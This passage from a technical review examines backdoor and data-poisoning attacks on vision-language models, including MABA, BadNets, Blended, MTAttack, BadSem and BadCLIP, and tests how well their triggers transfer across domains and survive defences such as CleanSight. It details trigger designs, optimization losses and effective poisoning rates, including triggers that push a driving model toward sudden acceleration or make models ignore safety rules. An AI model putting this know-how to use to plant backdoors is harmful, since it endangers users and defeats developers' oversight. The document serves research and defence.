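Liang and colleagues report no experiment that changes position alone. Such an experiment could show that attribution adds nothing, if ovals in random regions of the same total area worked as well as MABA. It could also show that placement matters even without the ovals, if a noise square worked much better on the skier than at a random position.

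The closest evidence comes from OursShape, the single central oval from the 2024 version, which uses no attribution. It succeeded on 93.7% of COCO photographs and 94.2% of Flickr30K photographs after Expressionism training, and on 77.0% and 82.3% after Realism training. On the 2025 scale, its average ASR-G is 0.98 for Expressionism and 0.83 for Realism, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 for MABA on the same model. OursShape would lead in both styles even if the printed headings were right.

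MABA's success rates in this experiment are unpublished, but its ASR-G scores set upper limits on them. After Expressionism training, MABA scored 0.81, meaning it kept 81% of its original success rate. Since the original rate was at most 100%, MABA succeeded on at most about 81% of photographs, while OursShape averaged 94%. After Realism training, MABA's limit is about 77%, and OursShape averaged 80%. The Realism gap is small enough to be chance, since each figure seems to come from a single training run.

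An attacker could therefore get most or all of MABA's advantage over BadNets on OpenFlamingo without attribution. Attribution may still help the small ovals, which could trail the large one because one large oval may be easier to detect than many small ones. People also tend to put their subject near the middle of a photograph, so a central oval may often cover it without any analysis. OursShape has other advantages over BadNets, since it never moves and covers about five times as much of the picture.

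### An independent test of MABA*

*BackdoorVLM* includes a simplified MABA* that uses Grad-CAM to choose the image regions. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the image trigger alone succeeded in at most 8.3% of cases on either model for any of the five attack goals, while the text trigger alone made both models refuse to answer in 100% of cases. MABA*'s perfect ASR-G on OpenFlamingo and Otter may also be due more to its text trigger (punctuation) than to its image trigger (ovals).

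The benchmark also has a version of the test in which the image trigger matters more. To train the model to depend on both triggers, the researchers added examples that paired only one of them with the normal answer. The image trigger's contribution is the success rate with both triggers minus the rate with the text trigger alone. The table shows this difference in percentage points, averaged over the five goals.

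| Image trigger | Placement | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | Random | 3.4 | 51.3 |
| VL-Trojan's optimized patch | Bottom-right corner | 79.4 | 70.5 |
| MABA*'s pattern | Regions chosen by Grad-CAM | 47.0 | 77.0 |

MABA*'s pattern and VL-Trojan's patch both contributed much more than a noise patch at a random position, even though VL-Trojan's patch stays in a corner, where it would rarely cover the main subject. An image trigger evidently doesn't have to cover important content to work well. A fixed position might be enough, although VL-Trojan's patch also has an optimized pattern, and the three attacks use different text triggers. The test involved no change of domain, so it measures how well the models learn these triggers, not how well the triggers carry over to new domains.

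### A yellow trigger for a yellow fruit

The oval's resemblance to a banana could explain some of the gain that Liang and colleagues attribute to MABA's design. OursShape, OursFrequency and DualKey all use a colour or pattern linked to the target word. Apart from Blended, these three triggers had the highest success rates on COCO after training on either style, ahead of BadNets, LowFrequency, WaNet and InputAware, which have no deliberate link to bananas.

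This pattern is only suggestive, because a text trigger also helps DualKey, and the three triggers differ from the others in many ways besides their connection to bananas. But the pattern fits the results at least as well as the attribution explanation does, since OursShape, OursFrequency and DualKey don't use attribution.

In the supplementary material's test of other target words, the oval worked equally well for all five, but this doesn't settle whether its resemblance to a banana helps. The test apparently used the original training images, on which BadNets succeeded almost every time at a 5% poisoning rate with a trigger that doesn't look like a banana. Any benefit from the resemblance would hardly show in such an easy test.

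### Is MABA harder to notice than Blended?

Blended carries over better than MABA, so the case for MABA depends partly on concealment. Liang and colleagues argue that a fixed pattern over the whole picture is less stealthy. In 2024, they measured how much each trigger alters a picture using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $P$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared change per pixel. Each 10-decibel increase in PSNR means the MSE is ten times smaller. Blended scored 14.5 decibels, BadNets 20.3, OursShape 23.7 and LowFrequency 26.4, so Blended's MSE was about eight times that of OursShape.

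The BadNets figure can't be an ordinary PSNR if the pictures were 224 pixels wide. Even if every pixel in the 16-pixel square changed from black to white, the PSNR would still be about 22.9. Liang and colleagues may have calculated it on pixel values rescaled for the model, without adjusting $P$. The ranking could still be useful, but the absolute values are doubtful.

PSNR is also a poor guide to what a person would notice. It averages the change over the whole picture, so a small, obvious mark can score better than faint grain spread across all of it. A yellow oval in the middle of a ski slope is easy to see. Anyone who looked through the dataset would see the same oval on one picture in 20, always next to a caption about bananas.

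Liang and colleagues (2025) describe MABA's trigger as easier to conceal but give no PSNR for it. If the mask keeps a third of the grid, the small ovals cover roughly 3% to 6% of the picture, compared with 2.5% for the single oval. They would then change more of the picture than OursShape does, while generalizing less well. Their changing position may make them harder for software to detect, but Liang and colleagues do not test this.

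### Very low poisoning rates

The paper's other headline result is a success rate of 97% with only 0.2% of the training data poisoned. It comes from the test with 350,000 examples, which Liang and colleagues drew from M3IT (a collection of instruction-tuning datasets), CC3M (captioned pictures from the web) and their own sets of altered images and text. The supplementary material gives these success rates on COCO:

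| Attack | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.48% | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| BadNets | 81.32% | 97.48% | 99.86% |
| LowFrequency | 76.52% | 93.52% | 96.35% |
| MABA | 95.32% | 97.50% | 98.06% |
| MABA* | 99.98% | 99.88% | 99.96% |

At the 0.2% rate, Blended and MABA* exceed 97% but MABA does not. MABA leads BadNets by 14 points at 0.2%, but the lead disappears at 0.5%, and BadNets is slightly ahead at 1%. Attribution helps here, if at all, only when there are few poisoned examples.

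There is also serious doubt that the MABA rows contain MABA's results. All three of MABA's COCO success rates are identical to those of OursShape in the 2024 version, as are all six CIDEr scores on COCO and Flickr30K. The Flickr30K success rates differ by less than 0.1 points. MABA*'s CIDEr scores are identical to those of OursFrequency, as are two of its three COCO success rates, but OursFrequency is a different attack because it has no text trigger.

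Separate training runs with different triggers would almost never match this closely. Liang and colleagues most likely kept the old results when they replaced the two triggers, and changed only the names. If so, the 95.32% comes from a single central oval, and the experiment provides no evidence about attribution. MABA's scores after restyled training differ from those of OursShape, so those appear to be new measurements.

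These results are a weak test of domain shift, whichever trigger produced them. The model trains on both ordinary and restyled photographs, and the test pictures are ordinary photographs. If even a tenth of the 700 poisoned examples at the 0.2% rate were ordinary photographs, that would be about three times as many as BadNets seemed to need in the mixing experiment. The model may therefore have already seen the trigger on the kind of picture used to test it. A stricter test would poison only the restyled pictures.

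### Tuning fewer parameters as a defence

At a 5% poisoning rate, every attack failed on LLaVA, where only 3 million parameters were tunable. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers could defend against backdoors by limiting how many parameters they tune. The rows labelled MABA and MABA* in this test show success rates of 1.6% and 1.7%, but they too match OursShape and OursFrequency exactly.

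The experiment doesn't show that such a model can still learn what the developer wants. LLaVA's CIDEr scores were between 49.7 and 51.4, compared with 85 to 91 for OpenFlamingo at the same poisoning rate. LLaVA may have failed to learn the backdoor because it learned very little from the dataset as a whole. Its CIDEr score before tuning would help settle this, but Liang and colleagues don't report it.

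The protection may also be fragile. The 2024 version reports that Blended reached 99.3% at a 10% poisoning rate, apparently on LLaVA, whereas every attack failed at 5%.

*BackdoorVLM* offers a better comparison, because it varies the tuning method within one model, LLaVA-1.5. One of the methods is LoRA, whose added weights form a correction to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, with $r$ small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and LoRA with $r=8$ trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

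The table shows how often a 30-pixel noise patch triggered each behaviour at a 5% poisoning rate. In the last two columns, the attacker tries to make the model call a car a banana or describe any picture as the Mona Lisa.

| Parts tuned | Refusal | Added phrase | Ignoring safety rules | Car as banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
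| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and connector, with LoRA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| All parts, with LoRA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.1% | 99.9% |

When the researchers tuned the language model and connector, LoRA produced a stronger backdoor than full tuning for all five goals. The models' scores on questions about clean images were only about one point lower. LoRA and full tuning may need different training settings, so this doesn't prove that LoRA is inherently more vulnerable.

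The number of trainable parameters is also a poor predictor across the other rows. The vision encoder is far smaller than the language model, yet tuning it alone produced the Mona Lisa description almost twice as often as tuning the language model. The result seems to depend on which parts the developer tunes as well as on how many weights they contain.

These results don't rule out a protective effect at 3 million trainable parameters. LoRA can train many more parameters than that, and *BackdoorVLM* does not give the size of its added matrices. LLaVA's count is also low enough that Liang and colleagues may have tuned only the connector, a setting that the benchmark's comparison leaves out. A proper test of the defence would vary the number of trainable parameters in a single model and compare backdoors at settings where the model learns the clean task equally well.

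## Transfer between photo collections and under image corruption

The photographs a user gives a backdoored model can differ from the attacker's even when the style is the same. They may come from a different collection, or they may be noisy or blurred.

### From COCO to Flickr30K

In the 2024 version of their study, Liang and colleagues first poisoned an unmodified tuning set from COCO. They tested each model on COCO and Flickr30K. The table shows the success rate on Flickr30K minus the rate on COCO, in percentage points.

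| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | +11.5 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Blended | −3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LowFrequency | +1.1 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| WaNet | −0.4 | +11.1 | +4.0 |
| InputAware | −19.4 | −4.8 | +8.4 |
| DualKey | −9.6 | +10.6 | +0.1 |

At the two higher rates, only InputAware did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar collection, and only at 5%. The large losses are at 1%, where InputAware lost almost half of its success and DualKey almost a third. (To illustrate how stable the attacks are, the paper quotes 97.62% and 99.50% for Blended, but those are BadNets' rates at 10%.)

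Liang and colleagues conclude that a change of test data hurts captioning more than it hurts backdoors, because CIDEr was about 89 on COCO and only 48 on Flickr30K. Most of that gap seems to come from the collections and their captions, since a similar gap appears when a model is tuned and tested on the same collection. In *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a LLaVA-1.5 model with a Blended backdoor scored 126 when tuned and tested on COCO, and 71 when tuned and tested on Flickr30K. The Flickr30K score was 56% of the COCO score in *MTAttack* and 54% in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

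### From Flickr30K to COCO

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite direction. Their attack, also called MTAttack, plants several triggers at once, each with its own answer. The triggers are faint patterns that the attacker must optimize on a copy of the model's vision encoder. The attacker has no control over the tuning.

The optimization gives each trigger its own region of the encoder's feature space. Let $\hat v_i$ be a picture with trigger $i$, $g$ the encoder, $p_i$ a learned centre for that trigger, and $p_0$ a learned centre for clean pictures. For each of the $N$ triggers, the attack minimizes

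$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\hat v_i,\,p_i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}e^{s(\hat v_i,\,p_k)}}+\lambda\,\lVert g(\hat v_i)-p_i\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the picture's features and a centre. The first term pushes the picture away from clean pictures and from the other triggers. The second draws all pictures with the same trigger together, whatever they show.

The researchers optimized the triggers on Flickr30K photographs, built a poisoned tuning set and tested the models on COCO. They compared MTAttack with five other attacks, including ReFool, which imitates a reflection, and the optimized patch from *VL-Trojan*. The table gives success rates with a single trigger.

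| Attack | MiniGPT-v2, Flickr30K | MiniGPT-v2, COCO | LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30K | LLaVA-1.5, COCO | Qwen2.5-VL, Flickr30K | Qwen2.5-VL, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 98.0% | 45.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| SIG | 78.8% | 27.5% | 93.0% | 82.5% | 9.4% | 3.3% |
| ReFool | 89.2% | 67.2% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 40.9% | 10.2% |
| WaNet | 83.9% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 30.4% |
| VL-Trojan | 94.4% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
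| MTAttack | 98.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% |

Blended lost more than half of its success on MiniGPT-v2, although both collections contain ordinary photographs. When the researchers tuned MiniGPT-v2 on COCO instead, Blended succeeded on 95.6% of COCO pictures and WaNet on 83.8%, so COCO pictures are not inherently harder to attack. Blended kept nearly all of its success on restyled images with OpenFlamingo, but the drop on MiniGPT-v2 suggests that this result may depend on the model or the exact overlay.

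These results also count against the rule that triggers carry over best when they are independent of the model. On MiniGPT-v2, the two attacks that retained the most success, MTAttack and VL-Trojan, both optimize their triggers with the encoder. But optimizing a trigger does not guarantee that it works, since VL-Trojan's patch barely worked against Qwen2.5-VL even on Flickr30K.

MTAttack did slightly better on COCO than on Flickr30K in all nine combinations of model and number of triggers (one, two or four). Given its design, a plausible reason is that the trigger largely determines the picture's features, so it matters less which collection the picture came from. If so, that would also support the idea that Blended succeeds by making the encoder produce similar features for triggered pictures.

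WaNet's 94.4% on Qwen2.5-VL is hard to interpret. A language model rated the poisoned model's captions for clean Flickr30K pictures at 30, compared with 77 to 81 for the other five attacks, so the poisoned model may have been giving the attacker's answer, or some other bad answer, without any trigger. The drop to 30.4% on COCO is therefore poor evidence of how well a warp transfers between photo collections.

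### A mismatch between image and question

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a mismatch between the picture and the question rather than a mark on the picture. In one example, the picture shows a cat wearing a green tie. The poisoned model answers "green" when asked the colour of the cat's tie, but "Bomb" when asked the colour of the dog's tie.

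The attacker can create a mismatch by changing a colour or object in either the question or the picture. Zhong and colleagues tested both kinds of change on LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2 Vision and two sizes of Qwen2-VL. They tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones from either VQAv2 or GQA, two collections of questions about photographs, then tested it on both collections. The success rates given here are averages over the four models, calculated from the published figures.

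| Mismatch | Tuned on VQAv2, tested on VQAv2 | Tuned on VQAv2, tested on GQA | Tuned on GQA, tested on GQA | Tuned on GQA, tested on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, edited question | 100.0% | 85.1% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Object, edited question | 99.8% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Colour, edited picture | 97.8% | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Object, edited picture | 97.1% | 95.4% | 93.2% | 99.8% |

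The backdoors transferred better from GQA to VQAv2 than in the other direction. Zhong and colleagues suggest that GQA's more structured design helps models learn the general idea of a mismatch. That could explain the results for edited questions, where the drop was about 14 points from VQAv2 to GQA but only 3 or 4 points from GQA to VQAv2.

In all four comparisons on edited pictures, models tuned on the other dataset had higher success rates than models tuned on the test dataset. On GQA's recoloured pictures, for example, the success rate was 99.7% for the VQAv2 models and 93.7% for the GQA models. Changing the dataset should not make a trigger easier to recognize, so the two sets of tests may have differed in some other way.

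The number of attempts per picture may explain this, because the score counts a success if any of several mismatches produces the attacker's answer. If each mismatch worked 30% of the time, five independent attempts would give a score of 83%. These scores are therefore not directly comparable with success rates for a patch, which gets one attempt.

Editing may also leave marks that become the real trigger. To test whether models respond to the mismatch itself, Zhong and colleagues took models poisoned with edited pictures and tried them on unedited pictures with altered questions. For VQAv2, the backdoors still worked in at least 93% of cases. For colour changes in GQA, the rates were 40%, 69%, 71% and 96% on the four models, so some of those backdoors probably relied partly on the edits.

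The paper reports no results on transfer between datasets for patches, and the baseline it calls MABA is a text trigger, not Liang and colleagues' image attack. Its tests within a single dataset do help show whether a patch works better in a fixed position. On VQAv2, a white square fooled Llama 3.2 Vision on 87% of colour questions when placed at random, but on only 2% when fixed in the bottom-right corner. BadNets' changing position is therefore probably not enough to explain its failures.

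### Poisoning a finished model with outside data

Lyu and colleagues study a different gap, between the attacker's public data and the unknown data used to train a finished model. Their attack, VLOOD, puts a 20-by-20-pixel patch on the pictures and inserts the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into otherwise normal captions. It combines the penalty for changing clean outputs with the reweighting of clean and poisoned examples, and adds a third term that keeps the predicted words close to the intended caption. On Flickr8k, another photo collection, the full method matched the 99.9% success rate of reweighting alone and raised CIDEr on clean pictures from 104.0 to 115.0. An attacker evidently doesn't need the original training data, at least when they control the training. But the comparison includes no model poisoned with the original data, so it doesn't show how much, if at all,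 the change of data lowered the success rate.

### What transfer between everyday photographs can show

COCO and Flickr30K both consist mostly of everyday scenes, and the model's task is to caption them. A model that had learned the narrow rule "noise square on an ordinary photograph means banana" could therefore pass a test on either collection. BadSem's two datasets are also similar, because Zhong and colleagues selected questions from both using the same lists of colours and objects, and created the mismatches with the same tools.

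An attack's success across photo collections does not reliably predict its success across image styles. At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets and WaNet both did at least as well on Flickr30K as on COCO, but both lost most of their success after training on restyled images.

A trigger's failure to transfer between two photo collections is more informative, because it shows that even a modest change can defeat the trigger. Blended's result on MiniGPT-v2 is the clearest example. Measuring the distance between the collections in the encoder's feature space would put these tests and the restyling tests on a common scale.

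### Noise, blur, brightness and snow

In their supplementary material, Liang and colleagues test three attacks with four kinds of damage from ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificial image corruptions.

| Corruption | Blended | LowFrequency | InputAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Snow | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

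The caption calls these figures attack success rates, but they may be ASR-G values, because the supplement gives its other success rates as percentages and ASR-G as a fraction. The difference is small for Blended, whose original success rate was close to 100%, but larger for InputAware, which originally succeeded on 53% of COCO photographs. If InputAware's 0.23 is a success rate, it kept about 43% of its original success, whereas if it is ASR-G, the attack succeeded on only about 12% of pictures. Blended does far better than InputAware under either interpretation.

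The supplement also doesn't specify whether the training pictures or the test pictures were corrupted. Liang and colleagues present the corruption as another domain shift, which suggests that they altered the training pictures, as in the restyling experiment, but ImageNet-C was designed for testing trained models, which suggests that they altered the test pictures. Nor does the supplement specify how severe the corruption was or which collection was used for testing.

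The order of the steps matters just as much. If the images were corrupted before the trigger was added, the pattern stayed intact and only its background changed, whereas corrupting them afterwards tested whether the damaged pattern still worked. Blended's score of 0.95 under motion blur hints that the corruption came first. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging ten independent noise pixels removes about two thirds of the noise's strength. Blended's layer is only 20% noise, so such a high score would be surprising if the blur came second.

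LowFrequency nearly failed under noise and snow, as it did after Realism training. No diffusion model was involved this time, so marks left by Stable Diffusion can't be the only cause of its weakness. Whether the same is true of BadNets is unknown, because the test left out both BadNets and MABA.

### Damaging the picture as a defence

A defender can also alter pictures to try to break the trigger while keeping the content recognizable. Wang and colleagues tried Gaussian blur, random cropping and JPEG compression on LLaVA-1.5 with Flickr30K. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that produced the attacker's intended answer for their trigger, with the share that produced any of the attacker's answers in brackets. These rates appear to come from models with four triggers.

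| Attack | No defence | Blur | Random crop | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 92.4% (99.8%) | 92.4% (99.9%) | 90.7% (99.8%) | 91.4% (99.7%) |
| VL-Trojan | 92.2% (99.9%) | 70.4% (99.8%) | 32.7% (99.6%) | 35.1% (98.0%) |
| MTAttack | 98.1% (100%) | 97.4% (100%) | 95.5% (100%) | 96.4% (100%) |

VL-Trojan's success rate fell sharply because the model became worse at distinguishing its four triggers. The triggers still activated a backdoor almost every time, so the success rate would probably have fallen very little for an attacker who wanted only one answer.

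This test was easy for the attacker, however, because Wang and colleagues applied the same degradation to all the training pictures. The models therefore learned the triggers in their degraded form. A defender who blurs only the user's pictures presents the model with a form of the trigger that was not in its training data.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied flips, shrinking and rotation to images only at test time. These changes barely reduced the attack's success rate on a poisoned LLaVA model but reduced it much more on a poisoned CLIP model. However, half of LLaVA's 3,000 tuning examples were poisoned in the main experiments. A backdoor learned from a few per cent of the data might be easier to break, as LowFrequency's results under corruption suggest.

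*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* also uses blur as a baseline defence. This is weaker than ordinary blur because, according to the appendix, it mixes 70% of a blurred picture with 30% of the original. A patch therefore keeps at least 30% of its contrast, and the standard Blended trigger works at 20%. Surviving this defence would not show that a patch could survive ordinary blur.

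Zhang and colleagues propose changing the model's attention instead. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers found that a trigger makes the model attend more to the image and less to the user's text. Their defence, CleanSight, measures this with a ratio for each attention head $h$ in a few middle layers $\ell$:

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\text{attention to image tokens}}{\text{attention to prompt tokens}}$$

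CleanSight collects the ratios in a vector $s$ and compares them with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from a small set of clean examples. If the distance $\lVert(s-\mu)/\sigma\rVert_2$ exceeds a threshold, it removes the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. On VQAv2 with LLaVA, this reduced a patch attack's success rate from 100% to zero. When 1% of the tuning data was poisoned, it reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 87.5% to 2.7%.

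The same ratio could help explain why BadNets fails on photographs after restyled training. If attention to the square still rises sharply but the model writes an ordinary caption, competition from the rest of the scene is the more likely cause. If it doesn't rise, the model has probably tied the trigger to the restyled pictures.

The undefended models in these experiments also weaken the case that tuning fewer parameters protects against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tuned only LLaVA-1.5's connector, and the patch still succeeded every time at a 1% poisoning rate, or about 30 poisoned examples. It failed completely at 0.1%. The small number of trainable weights therefore can't by itself explain why Liang and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA failed.

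CleanSight may wrongly flag clean pictures from unfamiliar domains, because it compares each picture's attention ratios with those from clean examples. In VQAv2 tests at different poisoning rates, it wrongly flagged up to 7% of clean inputs. If the clean examples are everyday photographs and the user submits an X-ray, the ratios could be unusual even without a trigger. CleanSight might then remove image tokens the model needs to answer correctly. Testing it on clean pictures from an unfamiliar domain would show how often this happens.

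## Medical, satellite, drawn and physical-world images

X-rays, satellite images and sketches differ from everyday photographs far more than COCO and Flickr30K differ from each other. Researchers have backdoored models for several of these image types, but have usually trained and tested each backdoor within one domain. A high success rate on X-rays then shows that a model can learn a trigger from X-rays, but not that a trigger learned on photographs would work on them.

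The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't always mean a change of domain either. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for Lyu and colleagues' VLOOD attack, whose training images can be the same kind as the user's.

### From photographs to sketches and satellite images

The clearest cross-domain results come from CLIP used as a classifier, rather than from a model that generates answers. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained a trigger on ImageNet photographs and tested it on sketches, artworks and satellite images.

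CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning replaces the words around the category name with trainable vectors and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. In BadCLIP, a small network $h$ computes these vectors from the picture, so a trigger on the picture also changes the text. The probability of category $i$ is

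$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(h(x),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(h(x),c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $c_i$ the category name and $\tau$ a constant from CLIP's training. The trigger $\delta$ is one layer of faint noise that the attacker adds to every target picture. The attacker trains $\delta$ and $h$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq 4$$

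where $t$ is the attacker's category and $y$ the correct one. The limit of 4, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255, makes the noise practically invisible. Training used only 16 pictures per category.

| Test images | Accuracy of unmodified CLIP | Accuracy with BadCLIP, no trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (the training domain) | 66.7% | 70.8% | 99.93% |
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs) | 60.8% | 63.9% | 100.0% |
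| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | 47.8% | 49.7% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 74.0% | 75.3% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 46.2% | 48.5% | 99.70% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 47.5% | 45.1% | 100.0% |

The trigger worked almost every time, even on satellite images that the model classified correctly less than half the time. Bai and colleagues kept the first ImageNet category as the target in these transfer tests. In ImageNet's standard order, that category is the tench, a freshwater fish, so the trigger apparently made CLIP label satellite images as tench.

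This is further evidence against the rule that triggers carry over best when they are independent of the model, because Bai and colleagues optimized their noise on CLIP itself. But it doesn't show that a trigger in a poisoned instruction-tuning dataset would carry over equally well. The BadCLIP attacker controls the training and supplies the network $h$ that the victim later runs. CLIP's encoders also stay frozen, so the noise has to exploit patterns that the image encoder already responds to strongly. A square of random noise isn't optimized to exploit such patterns, so the model must learn its meaning from the poisoned examples.

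The network $h$ seems essential for transfer to new categories. When Bai and colleagues replaced it with fixed vectors, the attack succeeded on 95.3% of pictures from the categories used in training, but on only 2.2% from new categories. With $h$, the rates were 99.5% and 99.0%. The new categories came from the same datasets, so this comparison doesn't show whether fixed vectors would also fail on sketches.

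*BadCLIP* also reports a cross-domain failure of BadEncoder, an older attack that retrains CLIP's image encoder on extra unlabelled pictures. Bai and colleagues tested it on STL10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, with "truck" as the target. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of pictures when the 5,000 extra pictures came from STL10, but on 11.5% when they came from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

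STL10 has ten equally common categories, so a fairly accurate classifier that ignored the trigger would label about 10% of the pictures as trucks. The attack therefore failed almost completely, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 91.3%. A larger SVHN set might have worked better, since BadEncoder needed many pictures even without a change of domain. With 1,000 extra pictures from STL10, its success rate was only 17.4%.

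### From edited street scenes to real photographs

A test on a driving model is much closer to the attacks on OpenFlamingo. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used ordinary objects, such as a red balloon, as triggers. They trained the model on street scenes into which a diffusion model had inserted the object, then tested it on photographs of real objects.

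Ni and colleagues started with 3,000 front-camera frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. An image editor altered the frames following instructions such as "Add a traffic cone in the street", and a language model rewrote the original driving advice to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They then tuned LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on the edited frames together with the 3,000 originals and their normal advice. When tuned without the originals, the models recommended the dangerous action for at least 96% of frames that did not contain the trigger object.

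On 1,000 other edited frames, the balloon made LLaVA-1.5 recommend sudden acceleration 89.5% of the time. (Another table in the paper gives 83.3% for what appears to be the same attack.) On 100 photographs of people holding real balloons, the rate was 92% (95% confidence interval about 85% to 96%), so there is no sign that the backdoor weakened.

The photographs also address a weakness in the test on edited frames. The image editor had processed every training picture with the trigger and none of the clean ones, so the model could have learned to respond to faint marks from the editor instead of the balloon. Stable Diffusion's marks may have affected the restyling experiment in a similar way. Real photographs contain no such marks, so the high success rate on them suggests that the model did not rely on the editor's marks.

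But the test lacks photographs of the same people without balloons, which would show whether the balloons triggered the response. The test photographs differed from nuScenes frames in many ways, and a poisoned model might recommend acceleration for any unfamiliar scene. Ni and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.3% "in real-world data", but this figure probably comes from the 1,000 unedited nuScenes frames, since one false alarm among their roughly 150 photographs would already be 0.7%.

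If the backdoor did respond to the balloon, prior knowledge may explain why it carried over. LLaVA's earlier training probably included many images of balloons, so the model only needs to connect a familiar object with a new answer, whereas a noise square has no familiar meaning. Showing the same model cartoon balloons could test this conjecture. Ni and colleagues also found that the attack failed more often in complicated scenes, such as one with many bicycles, which fits the idea that the rest of the picture can weaken a trigger's effect.

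When Ni and colleagues fine-tuned the football version of the model again on 3,000 clean back-camera pictures, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero. A backdoor that carries over to new pictures may therefore still disappear if the developer continues training on clean pictures, even ones that show a different view.

### A change of camera

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller change. Their model receives images from six cameras around a car. The trigger is a faint image of an object, such as a bicycle, that looks like a reflection. It makes the model begin its answer with a long, irrelevant passage, which delays the useful part and could be dangerous in a moving car.

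The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time when the reflection appeared in the front camera during both training and testing, and 37.3% of the time when it appeared in the front camera during training but the back camera during testing. Attacks trained with the back camera rarely worked on the front camera. This may be partly because the model learned the trigger less well from the back camera, since attacks on the side and back cameras were generally weaker even when the camera stayed the same.

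The exact rates are uncertain. Liu and colleagues say they used LLaMA-Adapter for this test, but 43.1% matches none of that model's main results at the standard 10% poisoning rate, and does match one of the results for the other model, Qwen2-VL. All six cameras show road scenes. Liu and colleagues also added the reflections digitally, so the test does not cover how a real reflection changes with the light or the angle of the glass.

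*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tests a physical trigger, an extra blue cup in the scene, on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and instructions into movements. After training with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks, the robot completed the attacker's movement in 46 of 80 trials with the cup present and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it failed 32 of 80 trials, so the trigger raised the failure rate from 40% to 90%. The poisoned demonstrations appear to come from the same robot, so this is a demanding test within one domain.

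### X-rays and tissue slides

Most medical studies also stay within one domain. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on four medical versions of CLIP, using three collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. The researchers trained prompt vectors together with a trigger combining faint noise and a 24-pixel patch in the bottom-left corner. For each collection, they trained on 32 images per class and tested on other images from the same collection.

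On the X-rays, BAPLe succeeded in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The number of poisoned pictures is unclear, because Hanif and colleagues describe 8 out of 288 as 5% when it is 2.8%. They also tested a BadNets patch with the same kind of prompt learning. On the same X-ray collections, it succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases with the model BioMedCLIP but in only 28% to 51% with MedCLIP. A patch on X-rays can therefore be hard for some models to learn even without a change of domain.

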